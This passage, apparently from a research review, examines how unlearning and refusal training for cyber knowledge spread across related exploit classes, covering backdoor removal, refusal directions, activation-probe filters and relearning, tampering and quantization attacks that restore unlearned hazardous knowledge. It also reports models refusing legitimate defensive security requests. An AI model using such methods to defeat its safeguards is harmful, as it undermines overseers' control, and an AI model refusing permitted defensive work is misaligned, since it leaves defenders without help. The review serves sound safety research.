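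The equal forgetting may also have occurred because gradient ascent simply taught the model not to answer questions in the template that all the Enron questions share, which asks for a given type of detail about a given person. Retraining results support this explanation. After further training on 50 examples, the model recovered 54% of the targeted details and 55% of the untargeted ones. With the same number of examples, the original model reached 61%, and a model that had never seen the emails reached only 13%. Most of the information must therefore have remained in the weights, and mainly suppression had spread to the untargeted details.

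Chen and colleagues stress that private details are isolated facts, unlike general knowledge, where one fact supports another. Skills at exploiting software are also connected, so we can learn little about them from the transfer ratio of 1.00. The gradient calculation, however, applies to any text. If passages on overflow and use-after-free exploits push a model's weights in similar directions, unlearning one should at first weaken the other, unless secure code in the retain set protects it. Since the email network failed to predict anything, we shouldn't assume that the CWE hierarchy will do better. Both reflect how people arrange the data, which a model's training need not follow.

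### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule, trained into a model, that makes a particular trigger in the input set off a particular behavior. Experiments with backdoors come closest to the design needed to test exploit classes. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes training models to stop responding to one trigger and then measuring how often each of the other triggers still worked. The results form a grid, with the removed backdoor on one axis and the tested backdoor on the other.

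Removing one backdoor often suppressed others, both in its own class and in other classes. Most of these effects were symmetric. For example, removing a backdoor that switches the language of the answer weakened one that changes capitalization, and vice versa. The two backdoors that make the model continue with a fixed text were an exception in every model. Removing backdoors from other classes left them working nearly every time, and their effects on each other were asymmetric.

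*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* suggests that unlearning one backdoor affects another more when removing them requires similar changes to the model. This resembles the explanation from private data, but it compares total changes to the model instead of gradients on single passages. It is still a hypothesis, but it offers a plausible reason why the fixed-text backdoors were an exception. Producing one memorized string may rely on different weights from altering the style of what the model would otherwise write.

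*Don't Shift the Trigger* reports that using plain gradient ascent to remove a backdoor shifts the trigger's effect to different classes, meaning different outputs of the model, instead of eliminating it. A test that checked only for the old output would miss this failure. The paper proposes limiting the strength of gradient ascent with a penalty, and reports that this removes the backdoor and preserves the model's usefulness.

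The grid is worth copying for exploit classes, with overflow, use-after-free, SQL injection and others on both axes. Its numbers are less transferable. A backdoor is a narrow rule that researchers planted, and a model can lose several at once by learning to ignore odd triggers. Skill at exploiting overflows depends on much other knowledge about programs and memory, and no comparably simple change in behavior would remove it along with neighboring skills. The symmetry may not carry over either. In the detection experiments by Al Atiiq and colleagues, training on out-of-bounds writes improved detection of out-of-bounds reads more than the reverse.

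### Holes in harmless knowledge

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looks for unwanted spread. It defines a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set doesn't contain the answer.

They searched in two ways. First, they had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the forget set, which they call *adjacent* questions. If the forget set mentioned mixing chemicals, for example, an adjacent question might be about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. Second, they trained another model to write questions, and rewarded it whenever the unlearned model's answer was bad. These *latent* questions could be about anything. A third model graded every answer from 1 to 10, where 1 usually means an incomplete or meaningless answer.

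The table shows the percentage of answers that scored 1 after unlearning, with MMLU scores before and after. The first three methods unlearned 50 harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons, and RMU unlearned hazardous biology.

| Method | Adjacent questions | Latent questions | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain training and random answers | 38.5 | 89.4 | 53.5 | 51.2 |
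| Gradient ascent with output matching | 75.2 | 89.4 | 53.5 | 51.6 |
| NPO with retain training | 31.7 | 82.3 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 | 58.5 | 57.4 |

None of the original models' answers to the adjacent questions scored 1. After RMU, the model couldn't give a coherent answer to a question about how virology relates to medicine and molecular biology. MMLU scores hardly changed, so a developer who relied on them would have missed nearly all of this damage.

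Ko and colleagues kept only latent questions that had already produced the worst possible answers during the search, so failure rates near 100% are almost guaranteed. These rates show that many questions can make the unlearned model fail, but not that a typical user would often ask one. The final set for RMU has only 75 questions. The adjacent questions are a fairer measure of the damage because the researchers wrote them without looking at how the unlearned model would respond.

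Even those results look much worse than those of Zhang and colleagues, whose models still answered 97% and 99% of related questions well. The training data probably explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 varied conversations as their retain set and trained the model to replace each harmful answer with a refusal. Without the refusals, the models responded to harmful requests with meaningless repetition. For the first three methods, Ko and colleagues used a narrower retain set, 817 questions about common misconceptions, and continued training until a classifier found no harmful answers. Collateral loss therefore seems to depend heavily on the training recipe, and a developer can't infer it from the method alone.

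None of the adjacent questions tests programming, but the way Ko and colleagues built them suggests where to look for damage. The keywords in a forget set on overflow exploits would include "buffer", "array" and "pointer", which C programmers use every day. If unlearning impairs a model's handling of these words in harmless contexts, it may damage the model's ordinary programming ability before it affects a neighboring exploit class.

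Repairing the holes was difficult. Ko and colleagues further trained the model from the first row of the table on the questions it had failed. After ordinary training, no adjacent answers scored 1, but the share of harmful answers rose from zero to 10%. With output matching, it rose to 90%. A new search found other holes in both repaired models, though fewer than before.

They also added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. Harmful answers stayed at zero, but the share of adjacent answers scoring 1 went from 38.5% to 8.1% in the first round, 65.2% in the second and 27.6% in the third. Each round used different questions from the latest search, which may be why the damage moved around instead of shrinking. A developer who protected array handling after unlearning overflows could likewise find that the next version of the model had become worse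 at something else.

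## Does suppressing one kind of harmful request suppress related ones?

The refusal training in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* covered many kinds of harm at once, so it doesn't show how far refusals spread when a model is trained to refuse only one kind. A developer who trains a model to refuse requests for SQL injection attacks needs to know whether it will also refuse requests about overflows, malware or ordinary bug fixing.

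### What a model learns from refusals

In its simplest form, refusal training combines the pairs of harmful requests and refusals with a second set, in which harmless requests have helpful answers:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{(x_h,\,y_r)}\left[\log f_\theta(y_r \mid x_h)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(x_b,\,y_b)}\left[\log f_\theta(y_b \mid x_b)\right]$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful request, $y_r$ is a refusal, $x_b$ is a harmless request, and $y_b$ is the answer to it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares this method with two others. One adds a few words of agreement before each refusal, so that the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply. The other is reinforcement learning, with rewards based on a fixed rule that classifies the model's own answers as harmful or not.

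*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that such training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average harmfulness score on adversarial prompts from 0.65 to 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) after a single pass through the training data.

The loss doesn't depend on why the model refuses. Suppose all the harmful examples ask for SQL injection attacks. A model could fit them with a narrow rule (refuse SQL injection requests) or a broad one (refuse anything that looks harmful), and the loss would be the same. If the model already has a general signal for harmful requests, making refusals depend on that signal is probably a smaller change than learning the narrow rule.

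The speed of learning fits this explanation. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained models on a mixture of harmful and harmless instructions. Within about 100 training steps, the models gave a fixed refusal almost word for word to harmful prompts, both those in the training data and new ones. They learned a fixed sentence unrelated to refusing just as readily, and also gave it in response to new harmful prompts. It looks as if the models already recognized harmful prompts as a group, so training only had to attach a response to the group. However, the new prompts did not come from new categories of harm.

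### One direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) presented evidence that one direction in activation space controls refusal. Removing it made models stop refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. The test requests covered ten categories, including malware and hacking. If nothing else controlled refusal, refusal training on any one category could easily affect them all.

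*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) summarizes studies from 2025 that found several independent refusal directions and showed that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, mostly at different tokens of the prompt. A model could therefore have a shared harm signal across different kinds of requests but separate refusal mechanisms, or the reverse.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 groups of requests that models tend to decline. Some of the requests were harmful, such as those for help with crimes, and others were too vague to answer or beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they concluded that the directions are distinct.

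These values are hard to interpret because Joad and colleagues subtracted the same average of harmless prompts from the average of nearly every group. If the averages for two groups and the harmless prompts were all equally far apart in activation space, they would form a triangle with 60-degree angles. The two groups would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though they were no closer to each other than to the harmless prompts.

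Adding any of the 11 directions increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. But after Joad and colleagues removed the direction for harmful requests, the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the vague or impossible ones, so the directions share only part of their effect.

Transfer between two kinds of refusal can also be stronger in one direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals on safety grounds with answers such as "I don't know". Probes trained on safety refusals were 80–86% accurate on the "I don't know" answers, but probes trained on those answers were only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals.

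For cyber requests, the most relevant results concern the signal for harm. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, wrote 100 pairs of prompts for each of 11 categories, one of which was malware. Each pair matched a harmful request with a similar harmless one. For example, a request for a virus that deletes files went with a request for a tool that backs them up. They computed a harm direction $v_c$ for each category and a general one, $v_g$, from pairs across all categories. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

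$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

where $\hat{v}_g$ is $v_g$ scaled to length one. If the remainder, $\tilde{v}_c$, still carries a sense of harm, adding it to the activations for a harmless request should make the model judge that request harmful.

In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, this happened often for hate and adult content and less often for four other categories, including illegal activity. There was little or no effect for the remaining five, which include malware. What is specific to malware in these models seems to be mostly its subject matter, while the general signal marks a malware request as harmful. Refusals that depend on that signal should therefore spread easily from malware to other harmful requests, and presumably between exploit classes too.

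Models also represent the categories separately. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that a probe could tell ten categories of harmful request apart, with AUROCs from 0.889 to 0.972. But the average AUROC was already 0.903 at the first layer, where a model has done little beyond encoding the individual words, so much of the separation may come from differences in vocabulary.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a test that left out each of 14 harm categories in turn. A probe was trained on Llama's activations for the other categories and then transferred to a different model, Falcon-Mamba, where it recognized the missing category with an AUROC of 1.00 every time. This is weaker evidence of a shared signal than the score suggests, because the harmful and harmless prompts in that dataset are so easy to distinguish that almost any overlap would have been enough.

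Refusal may not depend on the harm signal in every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) covers four models. Only two fit the pattern of refusal depending on the harm signal, and only one of those has causal evidence for it. In a third model, refusal follows moral content more broadly, and the fourth is unclear.

### Training on one category and testing others

Adding a direction pushes a model toward refusing any request, while training can teach it to refuse some requests and answer others, so the steering results can't show how far refusal training spreads. *C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. It changed models to refuse requests from one of five categories: crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content.

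For each category, they first identified the parts of the model most involved in refusing. They then trained only those parts in two copies of the model, one to refuse harmful requests and the other to comply. Finally, they added the difference between the two copies to the original weights, changing less than 5% of them.

The table shows the percentage of requests that two of the models refused on SORRY-Bench, a separate refusal test. "Same" means the training category matched the test category. Some test sets also include closely related kinds of request.

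| Test requests | Llama-3.1-8B: before | Trained on crime | Trained on same | Gemma-3-4B: before | Trained on crime | Trained on same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 63.9 | 92.8 | 92.8 |
| Hate | 76.2 | 95.0 | 86.2 | 65.0 | 92.5 | 83.8 |
| Health | 50.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Legal | 65.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.0 | 95.0 | 75.0 |
| Sexual | 67.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 97.5 |

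In every case but one, training on crime increased refusals in another category at least as much as training on that category did. The choice of training category hardly seems to matter. The transfer ratio isn't very useful here, because Llama-3.1-8B already refused 88.3% of the crime requests and had little room to improve. Its ratio from crime to health would be 4.0.

The models hadn't learned to refuse everything. After the crime training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 2.6% of the harmless prompts in another test, up from 1.2%. But the spread could still be unwelcome to a developer who wanted to block only help with crimes. The model would also refuse most of the health and legal questions in this test, some of which the developer may have wanted it to answer.

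The numbers are rough because the test has only ten prompts for each of its 44 detailed categories, and the health results probably rest on ten. The method may also exaggerate how much the categories share, because Kasliwal and colleagues used the same stock refusals for all of them, which favors learning one habit. The same problem affects their finding that different categories rely on overlapping parts of the model. For each category, they selected the 20% of candidate parts most involved in refusal. For any two categories, the parts selected for both averaged 57% of the parts selected for at least one, compared with about 11% for random selection.

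They report no separate result for cyber requests. The best evidence for those comes from an experiment that disables weights instead of training refusals. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each weight contributes to harmful answers of one kind, such as malware. They set the weights that contributed most to zero, except for any that also mattered for harmless tasks. They excluded requests that belonged to two categories, such as one for malware that steals personal data.

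In experiments, disabling the weights for malware substantially reduced harmful answers about hate speech, physical harm and adult content, and disabling the weights for other categories had similar effects. The disabled weights made up only about 0.0005–0.001% of a model's total, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model. The drop persisted when the model could not refuse, so it was not due only to more refusals.

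Even so, Orgad and colleagues think that most of the knowledge survived. The altered models could still explain why a request was harmful, and further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, although some of these had the right form but no usable content. The effect that spread was therefore mostly a change in what the models would produce. The altered models also refused some harmless requests more often, such as questions about personal finance.

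The shared mechanism may itself result from safety training. Orgad and colleagues could disable harmful answers with little other damage mainly in models that had already been safety-trained. Across a series of versions of the open model OLMo, this became possible to a degree beyond refusal alone only after the model was trained to prefer some answers over others. If so, a model's harm categories may be connected partly because developers trained it to treat them alike.

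No published experiment seems to have trained a model to refuse requests involving one exploit class and then tested it on others. Refusal spreads easily from requests about crime to requests for legal advice, so it would probably also spread from SQL injection to buffer overflows. It is harder to keep the model from also refusing to help people fix those flaws.

### What defenders lose

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measures refusals in 2,390 conversations from a defensive security competition, where every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 19.5% for a safety-focused model, 10.2% for a frontier model and 6.6% for an open model.

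Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. The paper calls this vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal and suggests that models match keywords instead of judging intent. But if those two groups make up the whole sample, only about 5% of the conversations contained such words. Those conversations would account for roughly one in eight refusals, so most refusals must have had some other cause.

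The training method also affects how many harmless requests a model refuses. When Kasliwal and colleagues changed Llama-3.1-8B without first selecting the parts most involved in refusal, it refused 86.0% of crime requests and 15.4% of harmless ones. With that selection, it refused 83.6% of crime requests and 2.6% of harmless ones. A developer can therefore avoid many of the refusals of harmless requests, at least on prompts like theirs, which don't focus on defensive security.

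Another option is to judge the answer instead of the request. OpenAI moved in this direction with "safe completions", which aim to give as much help as it considers safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that models trained this way were at least as safe as models trained to refuse, and more helpful. The safety improvement over an earlier OpenAI model was especially large for dual-use requests (those with both harmless and harmful uses) in a category that includes cybercrime as well as chemical and biological weapons. The benefit for security work alone could therefore be larger or smaller.

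### Filters with an adjustable reach

If a filter sits outside the main model's weights, a developer can change how much it blocks without retraining that model. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect cyber misuse from the activations of Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. In long test conversations where a model acts as an agent, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages.

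The probe gives each token a score, and the developer chooses the score that triggers an alert. Alfano and colleagues tried two thresholds, one tuned to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations in a separate dataset and the other at most 5%. The table shows the percentage flagged in tests on other kinds of data.

| Setting | Harmful cyber requests | Harmless security requests | Harmless coding sessions |
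|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67.6 | 2.00 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 78.7 | 5.73 | 0.56 |

Moving to the 5% setting catches about 11 more of every 100 harmful requests but nearly triples the false alarms on security questions. They are also ten times as common as false alarms on coding sessions, even though a session can contain many requests. As with refusals, these false alarms mostly affect defenders.

Even a small error rate matters when most requests are harmless. Suppose a service gets 10,000 security requests and 100 of them are harmful. At the 5% setting, the probe would flag about 79 of the harmful requests and 567 of the harmless ones, so nearly nine flags in ten would be mistakes.

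A second check can remove some of these mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic by examining the model's activations. Whatever the probe flags goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Running this larger classifier only on flagged traffic saves compute, but a harmful request that the probe misses never reaches the classifier.

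In a July 2026 post, Anthropic explained what the cyber classifiers for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, should block. The table lists the four categories with some of Anthropic's examples.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sending out stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
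| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, repairing known flaws, analyzing malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless work. It uses a "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The boundary between high-risk and low-risk vulnerability finding also depends on competitors' models. As those models get better at finding flaws, more vulnerability finding moves into the low-risk category, even if Fable 5 stays the same.

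This policy lists exploit development as a single category, whether the flaw is an overflow or an SQL injection, and none of its categories follows the CWE. It therefore covers neighboring exploit classes by design. It is unclear whether the classifiers catch each class equally well, because Anthropic reports their coverage of harmful requests only as a total.

For Claude Opus 5, whose system card is dated July 24, 2026, Anthropic kept most of the Fable 5 rules but allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still block the same work on compiled binaries, the machine-code files in which most commercial software is distributed. Anthropic reasons that developers have the source code of their own programs, while attackers often have only the binary. The distinction is imperfect because attackers can also read open-source code, and defenders sometimes have to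 examine programs without the source.

On a sample of real traffic, Opus 5's safeguards blocked far less vulnerability finding in source code than Fable 5's did, but only slightly less in binaries. They also blocked significantly less defensive coding while catching nearly as many harmful requests. This resembles a transfer test in reverse, in which Anthropic stopped suppressing one activity and the blocking of its closest neighbor hardly changed. However, Anthropic drew the vulnerability-finding sample from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, so the comparison leaves out anything the probes missed.

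The boundary also bears on an argument that Willison (2026) quoted in June, during a dispute over prompts that had got security help from Fable 5. According to the quoted passage, the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and nobody could remove the ability to answer them "without making the model worse at fixing bugs and verifying patches". That may well be true of removing the ability, but a filter can leave it intact and block only some uses. For example, a filter can block vulnerability finding in binaries while allowing malware analysis, which often requires reading the same kind of machine code. But it can't tell a defender from an attacker who sends the same source code with the same question.

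The filter may also affect some exploit classes more than others, even though none of its rules mention exploit classes. A block on compiled code probably hinders finding memory flaws more than finding SQL injection. A researcher who saw only the filtered answers might therefore wrongly conclude that the model was worse at finding memory flaws.

With the production classifiers off, Opus 5 refused only 0.09% of harmless but sensitive questions in a general test, and Fable 5 refused 0.01%. The questions cover 16 policy areas, so the test is weak evidence about security work in particular, but Fable 5's broad blocking of cyber requests seems to have come mainly from its classifiers. Opus 5 also produced working exploits when Anthropic tested its hacking skills with the safeguards off. Security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks can have some of the blocks lifted and use those skills,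 with no change to the model's weights.

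## If part of the removed knowledge is taught again, does the rest return?

Unlike a filter, unlearning is supposed to leave none of the targeted knowledge in the model. Researchers check this with relearning tests, retraining an unlearned model on part of what it seems to have lost to see whether the rest returns.

If teaching a model part of the removed knowledge also brings back the rest, and the retraining material didn't contain the rest, the model must still have held it. A single change in the model had probably hidden all of the items, and retraining on a few reversed it. If the same change hid both overflows and SQL injection, anyone who taught the model about overflows again could also bring back SQL injection.

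### A test with independent facts

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a version of this test that later researchers have adopted. They randomly split a set of facts into two groups, T and V, and had a model unlearn both. They then retrained it on T and measured its accuracy on V.

The test works only if the facts are independent, so that knowing those in T doesn't help anyone guess those in V. Otherwise a model that had truly lost everything could work out some of V from T, and the result would look like hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger define complete removal as

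$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where *Y* is the answer to a question, θ is the original model's weights, *U* is the unlearning process and *I* is mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about the other. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. After complete removal, the weights should be no different from what they would have been if the right answer were 1949.

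They used dates of 20th-century events, groups of MMLU subjects with little in common, and a reduced version of WMDP. The full WMDP was unsuitable because some of its questions rely on the same information and others test skills. They reported the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

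The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three of these datasets. The methods were RMU, gradient ascent with retain training, and training on wrong answers, all in versions that kept most of the model's other knowledge.

The formula somewhat overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% on four-option questions and the retrained one scores 53%, a recovery rate of 88%. A model that had lost all the knowledge would score about 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 42%. If we count only the points above chance, the retrained model has still recovered 28 of 35, or 80%.

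The result was different on a fourth dataset, where Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth years of invented people and then had it unlearn them. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods had removed nearly all of that knowledge. The recovery rate after RMU stayed high. Facts a model has only just learned may be easier to remove than facts from its original training, so tests on invented facts can make unlearning look more permanent than it would be for knowledge of real exploits.

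The birth years also serve as a control, because retraining on some of them doesn't teach a model the others. This is less certain for other data. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, a 2025 paper, reports that training on facts about some invented people considerably improved accuracy on questions about others, although the facts were unrelated. Perhaps the models learned something about how the questions worked. Deeb and Roger partly allowed for this by also retraining the original model, but they had no model that had never learned the 20th century's dates or WMDP's facts.

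If the rest doesn't return, that doesn't prove it was removed either. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. Similarly, if each exploit class were suppressed by a separate mechanism, retraining on some classes might not restore the others, even if every skill were still in the weights.

### Harmless text can be enough

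Retraining can bring removed knowledge back even when the material comes from outside the forget set. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, had models unlearn WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts, then trained them on harmless public information that was loosely related to the test questions but didn't answer them. GPT-4 graded the models' written answers from 1 to 10. In one set of runs, Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1.00 after unlearning with NPO and 5.08 after the harmless training.

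Part of that gain may be recovered fluency. The grades measure how relevant an answer is to the question, so an unlearned model that writes nonsense gets the lowest grade even if it still contains the knowledge. The result also depends on the test. After RMU, Hu and colleagues could easily restore multiple-choice answers but couldn't get the model to complete sentences properly.

A small experiment with lists of first names tested the effect of relatedness. The model memorized lists in which "Mark" followed "Anthony", then unlearned them. Further training on text that contained "Anthony" but never "Mark" restored the pair in every test when the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, in 23% of tests when it had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once. Training on one name was more likely to restore the other when the model had linked the two more strongly.

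*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that when retraining brings back unlearned knowledge, shared sentence structure matters more than shared topic, which plays only a limited role. Topic probably still matters, since *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that retraining within the unlearned subject undoes more of the unlearning than training on unrelated tasks does. The role of structure is a reason to expect that reteaching one exploit class would bring back others, because descriptions of overflows and of SQL injection tend to follow the same pattern (a flaw, an input that triggers it and the resulting damage).

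### Eleven tests of eight methods

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's activations or weights. They also released 64 of the unlearned models.

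The table shows some of their results, with the percentage of WMDP's biology questions answered correctly and a fluency score out of 10. Guessing would get about 25% of the questions right.

| Method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
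| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Tampering restored nearly all the accuracy that rerouting had removed, although rerouting looks almost perfect when the only attacks are prompts. Retraining recovered more than 30 percentage points within 16 weight updates for every method that had kept the model useful. For six of the eight methods, a single update restored more than 25 points.

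The 25-point gain from a single update is strong evidence that a shared mechanism was suppressing many of the answers. The gain equals roughly 320 of WMDP's biology questions, and one small batch of text could hardly have taught the model that many answers. Che and colleagues also found that three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked across models, which suggests that different attacks exploit related weaknesses.

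But Che and colleagues retrained the models on texts from the same field as the questions and didn't separate independent facts as Deeb and Roger had. Their results are therefore better evidence of how easily a model regains its accuracy than of which untaught facts return. Che and colleagues also acknowledge that models not based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct might behave differently.

### Compression without any teaching

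Developers often compress a model before releasing it by storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the compression rounds each weight to the nearest one. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that this compression partly undid gradient-based unlearning. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose by up to 5 percentage points according to the abstract, or 6 to 7 according to the main text. The paper cites earlier work that reported recovery of up to 83%.

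They attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the values that weights round to are about 0.00084 apart, while gradient-based unlearning typically changes a weight by only a few millionths. Most weights therefore round to the same value as before unlearning.

But rounding doesn't cancel every change. If a change is 1/400 of the distance between two values, about one weight in 400 will be close enough to a boundary to round differently, and will then move by the whole distance. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is about 20 million weights. This could explain why Sadhu and colleagues saw only a modest recovery.

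Compression adds no new knowledge to a model, so any knowledge that returns must have remained in the weights. Compression also isn't designed to target particular subjects. If a developer had unlearned several exploit classes through many tiny weight changes, compression might weaken the unlearning of all of them at once.

Sadhu and colleagues' method makes larger changes to about 3% of the weights. After compression, the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions fell by another 4 points. Methods that survived compression in their other experiments mostly did so because they had hardly changed the model, lowering accuracy on the forget set by only 1.6 points on average.

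### Cybersecurity facts in 2026

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to cybersecurity questions from WMDP. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. The middle columns are for facts left out of the retraining.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts | MMLU after unlearning |
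|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

MLP breaking pushes the outputs of some of the model's components away from their original directions. Two additions, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) and minor component unlearning (MCU), steer training away from directions that many passages share. Using both reduced the accuracy the model regained from almost all of what it had lost to less than six points, and the model kept nearly all its general knowledge.

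Xiao and colleagues explain the difference with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a model's activations vary most. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation across the forget set. Unlearning mainly changes activations along these, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. With some simplifying assumptions, they estimate the share of the change along direction *k* that retraining reverses as

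$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,t}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, *t* is the amount of retraining and *c* is a constant. Suppose retraining reverses 95% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining would reverse only about 3%.

Many different passages use the dominant directions, so retraining on any of those passages could restore the directions and, with them, knowledge from the other passages. As a check, Xiao and colleagues steered the training away from random directions instead. Accuracy after retraining was then 37.6%, compared with 31.6% when they avoided the dominant ones. The difference in gains was larger, at 17.7 points for the random version and 5.7 for the dominant one, but the random version started at 19.9%, below chance, so its first five points may only have brought it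 back to guessing.

Training on material that the model never lost can also restore cyber knowledge. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 58.3% on WMDP's cyber questions before unlearning with RMU and 47.9% afterward. Further training on the retain set alone raised the score to 55.2%, recovering about 70% of the loss.

Their defense relies on a simple property of training. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation that the weight receives as input:

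$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is that activation and $\delta_i$ measures how much the loss would change with the output. If a weight's input is zero for all the retain text, training on that text can't change the weight. The method therefore deletes weights that are much more active on forget text than on retain text. After the deletion, accuracy on the cyber questions was 42.9%, still well above chance, and training on the retain set didn't raise it. But MMLU fell from 78.8% to 66.8%.

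Chen, Hsieh and colleagues warn that the protection weakens if the retraining includes material from the forget set, because that material activates the deleted weights' inputs again. Retraining on a neighboring exploit class, such as use-after-free flaws, could also help restore knowledge of overflows if text about both activates many of the same inputs.

### How defenses have held up

Several earlier defenses did poorly when other researchers tested them. Deeb and Roger found that a model protected with representation noising could reach the same accuracy after retraining as an unprotected one. Tamper attack resistance withstood Che and colleagues' attacks much better, but the model could barely write fluent text. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations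 during unlearning to teach it to withstand tampering, added only 0.03 to the average robustness of NPO. Xiao and colleagues got inconsistent gains from sharpness-aware minimization, which searches for weights where small changes make little difference.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a test closer to the question of exploit classes, because it divides the forgotten facts by topic. After a model had unlearned five topics, the researchers taught it two of them again. It then correctly answered 3 to 9 of 60 questions on the other three topics, depending on the length of the retraining. So recovery across topics isn't inevitable. The same paper reports that a model unlearned using NPO with sharpness-aware minimization rose to 58% accuracy after retraining on unrelated facts, but this was in a different test, so the results aren't directly comparable.

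Two other defenses also limited how much removed knowledge returned after retraining. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports that its method kept accuracy below 40% after retraining on similar but distinct material. Most other methods reached around 50%, and guessing gave 35%. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how the training program updates the weights. With every unlearning objective tested, less of the forgotten text came back after the model relearned a small part of it. With the NPO objective, the result stayed close to that of a model that had never seen the text.

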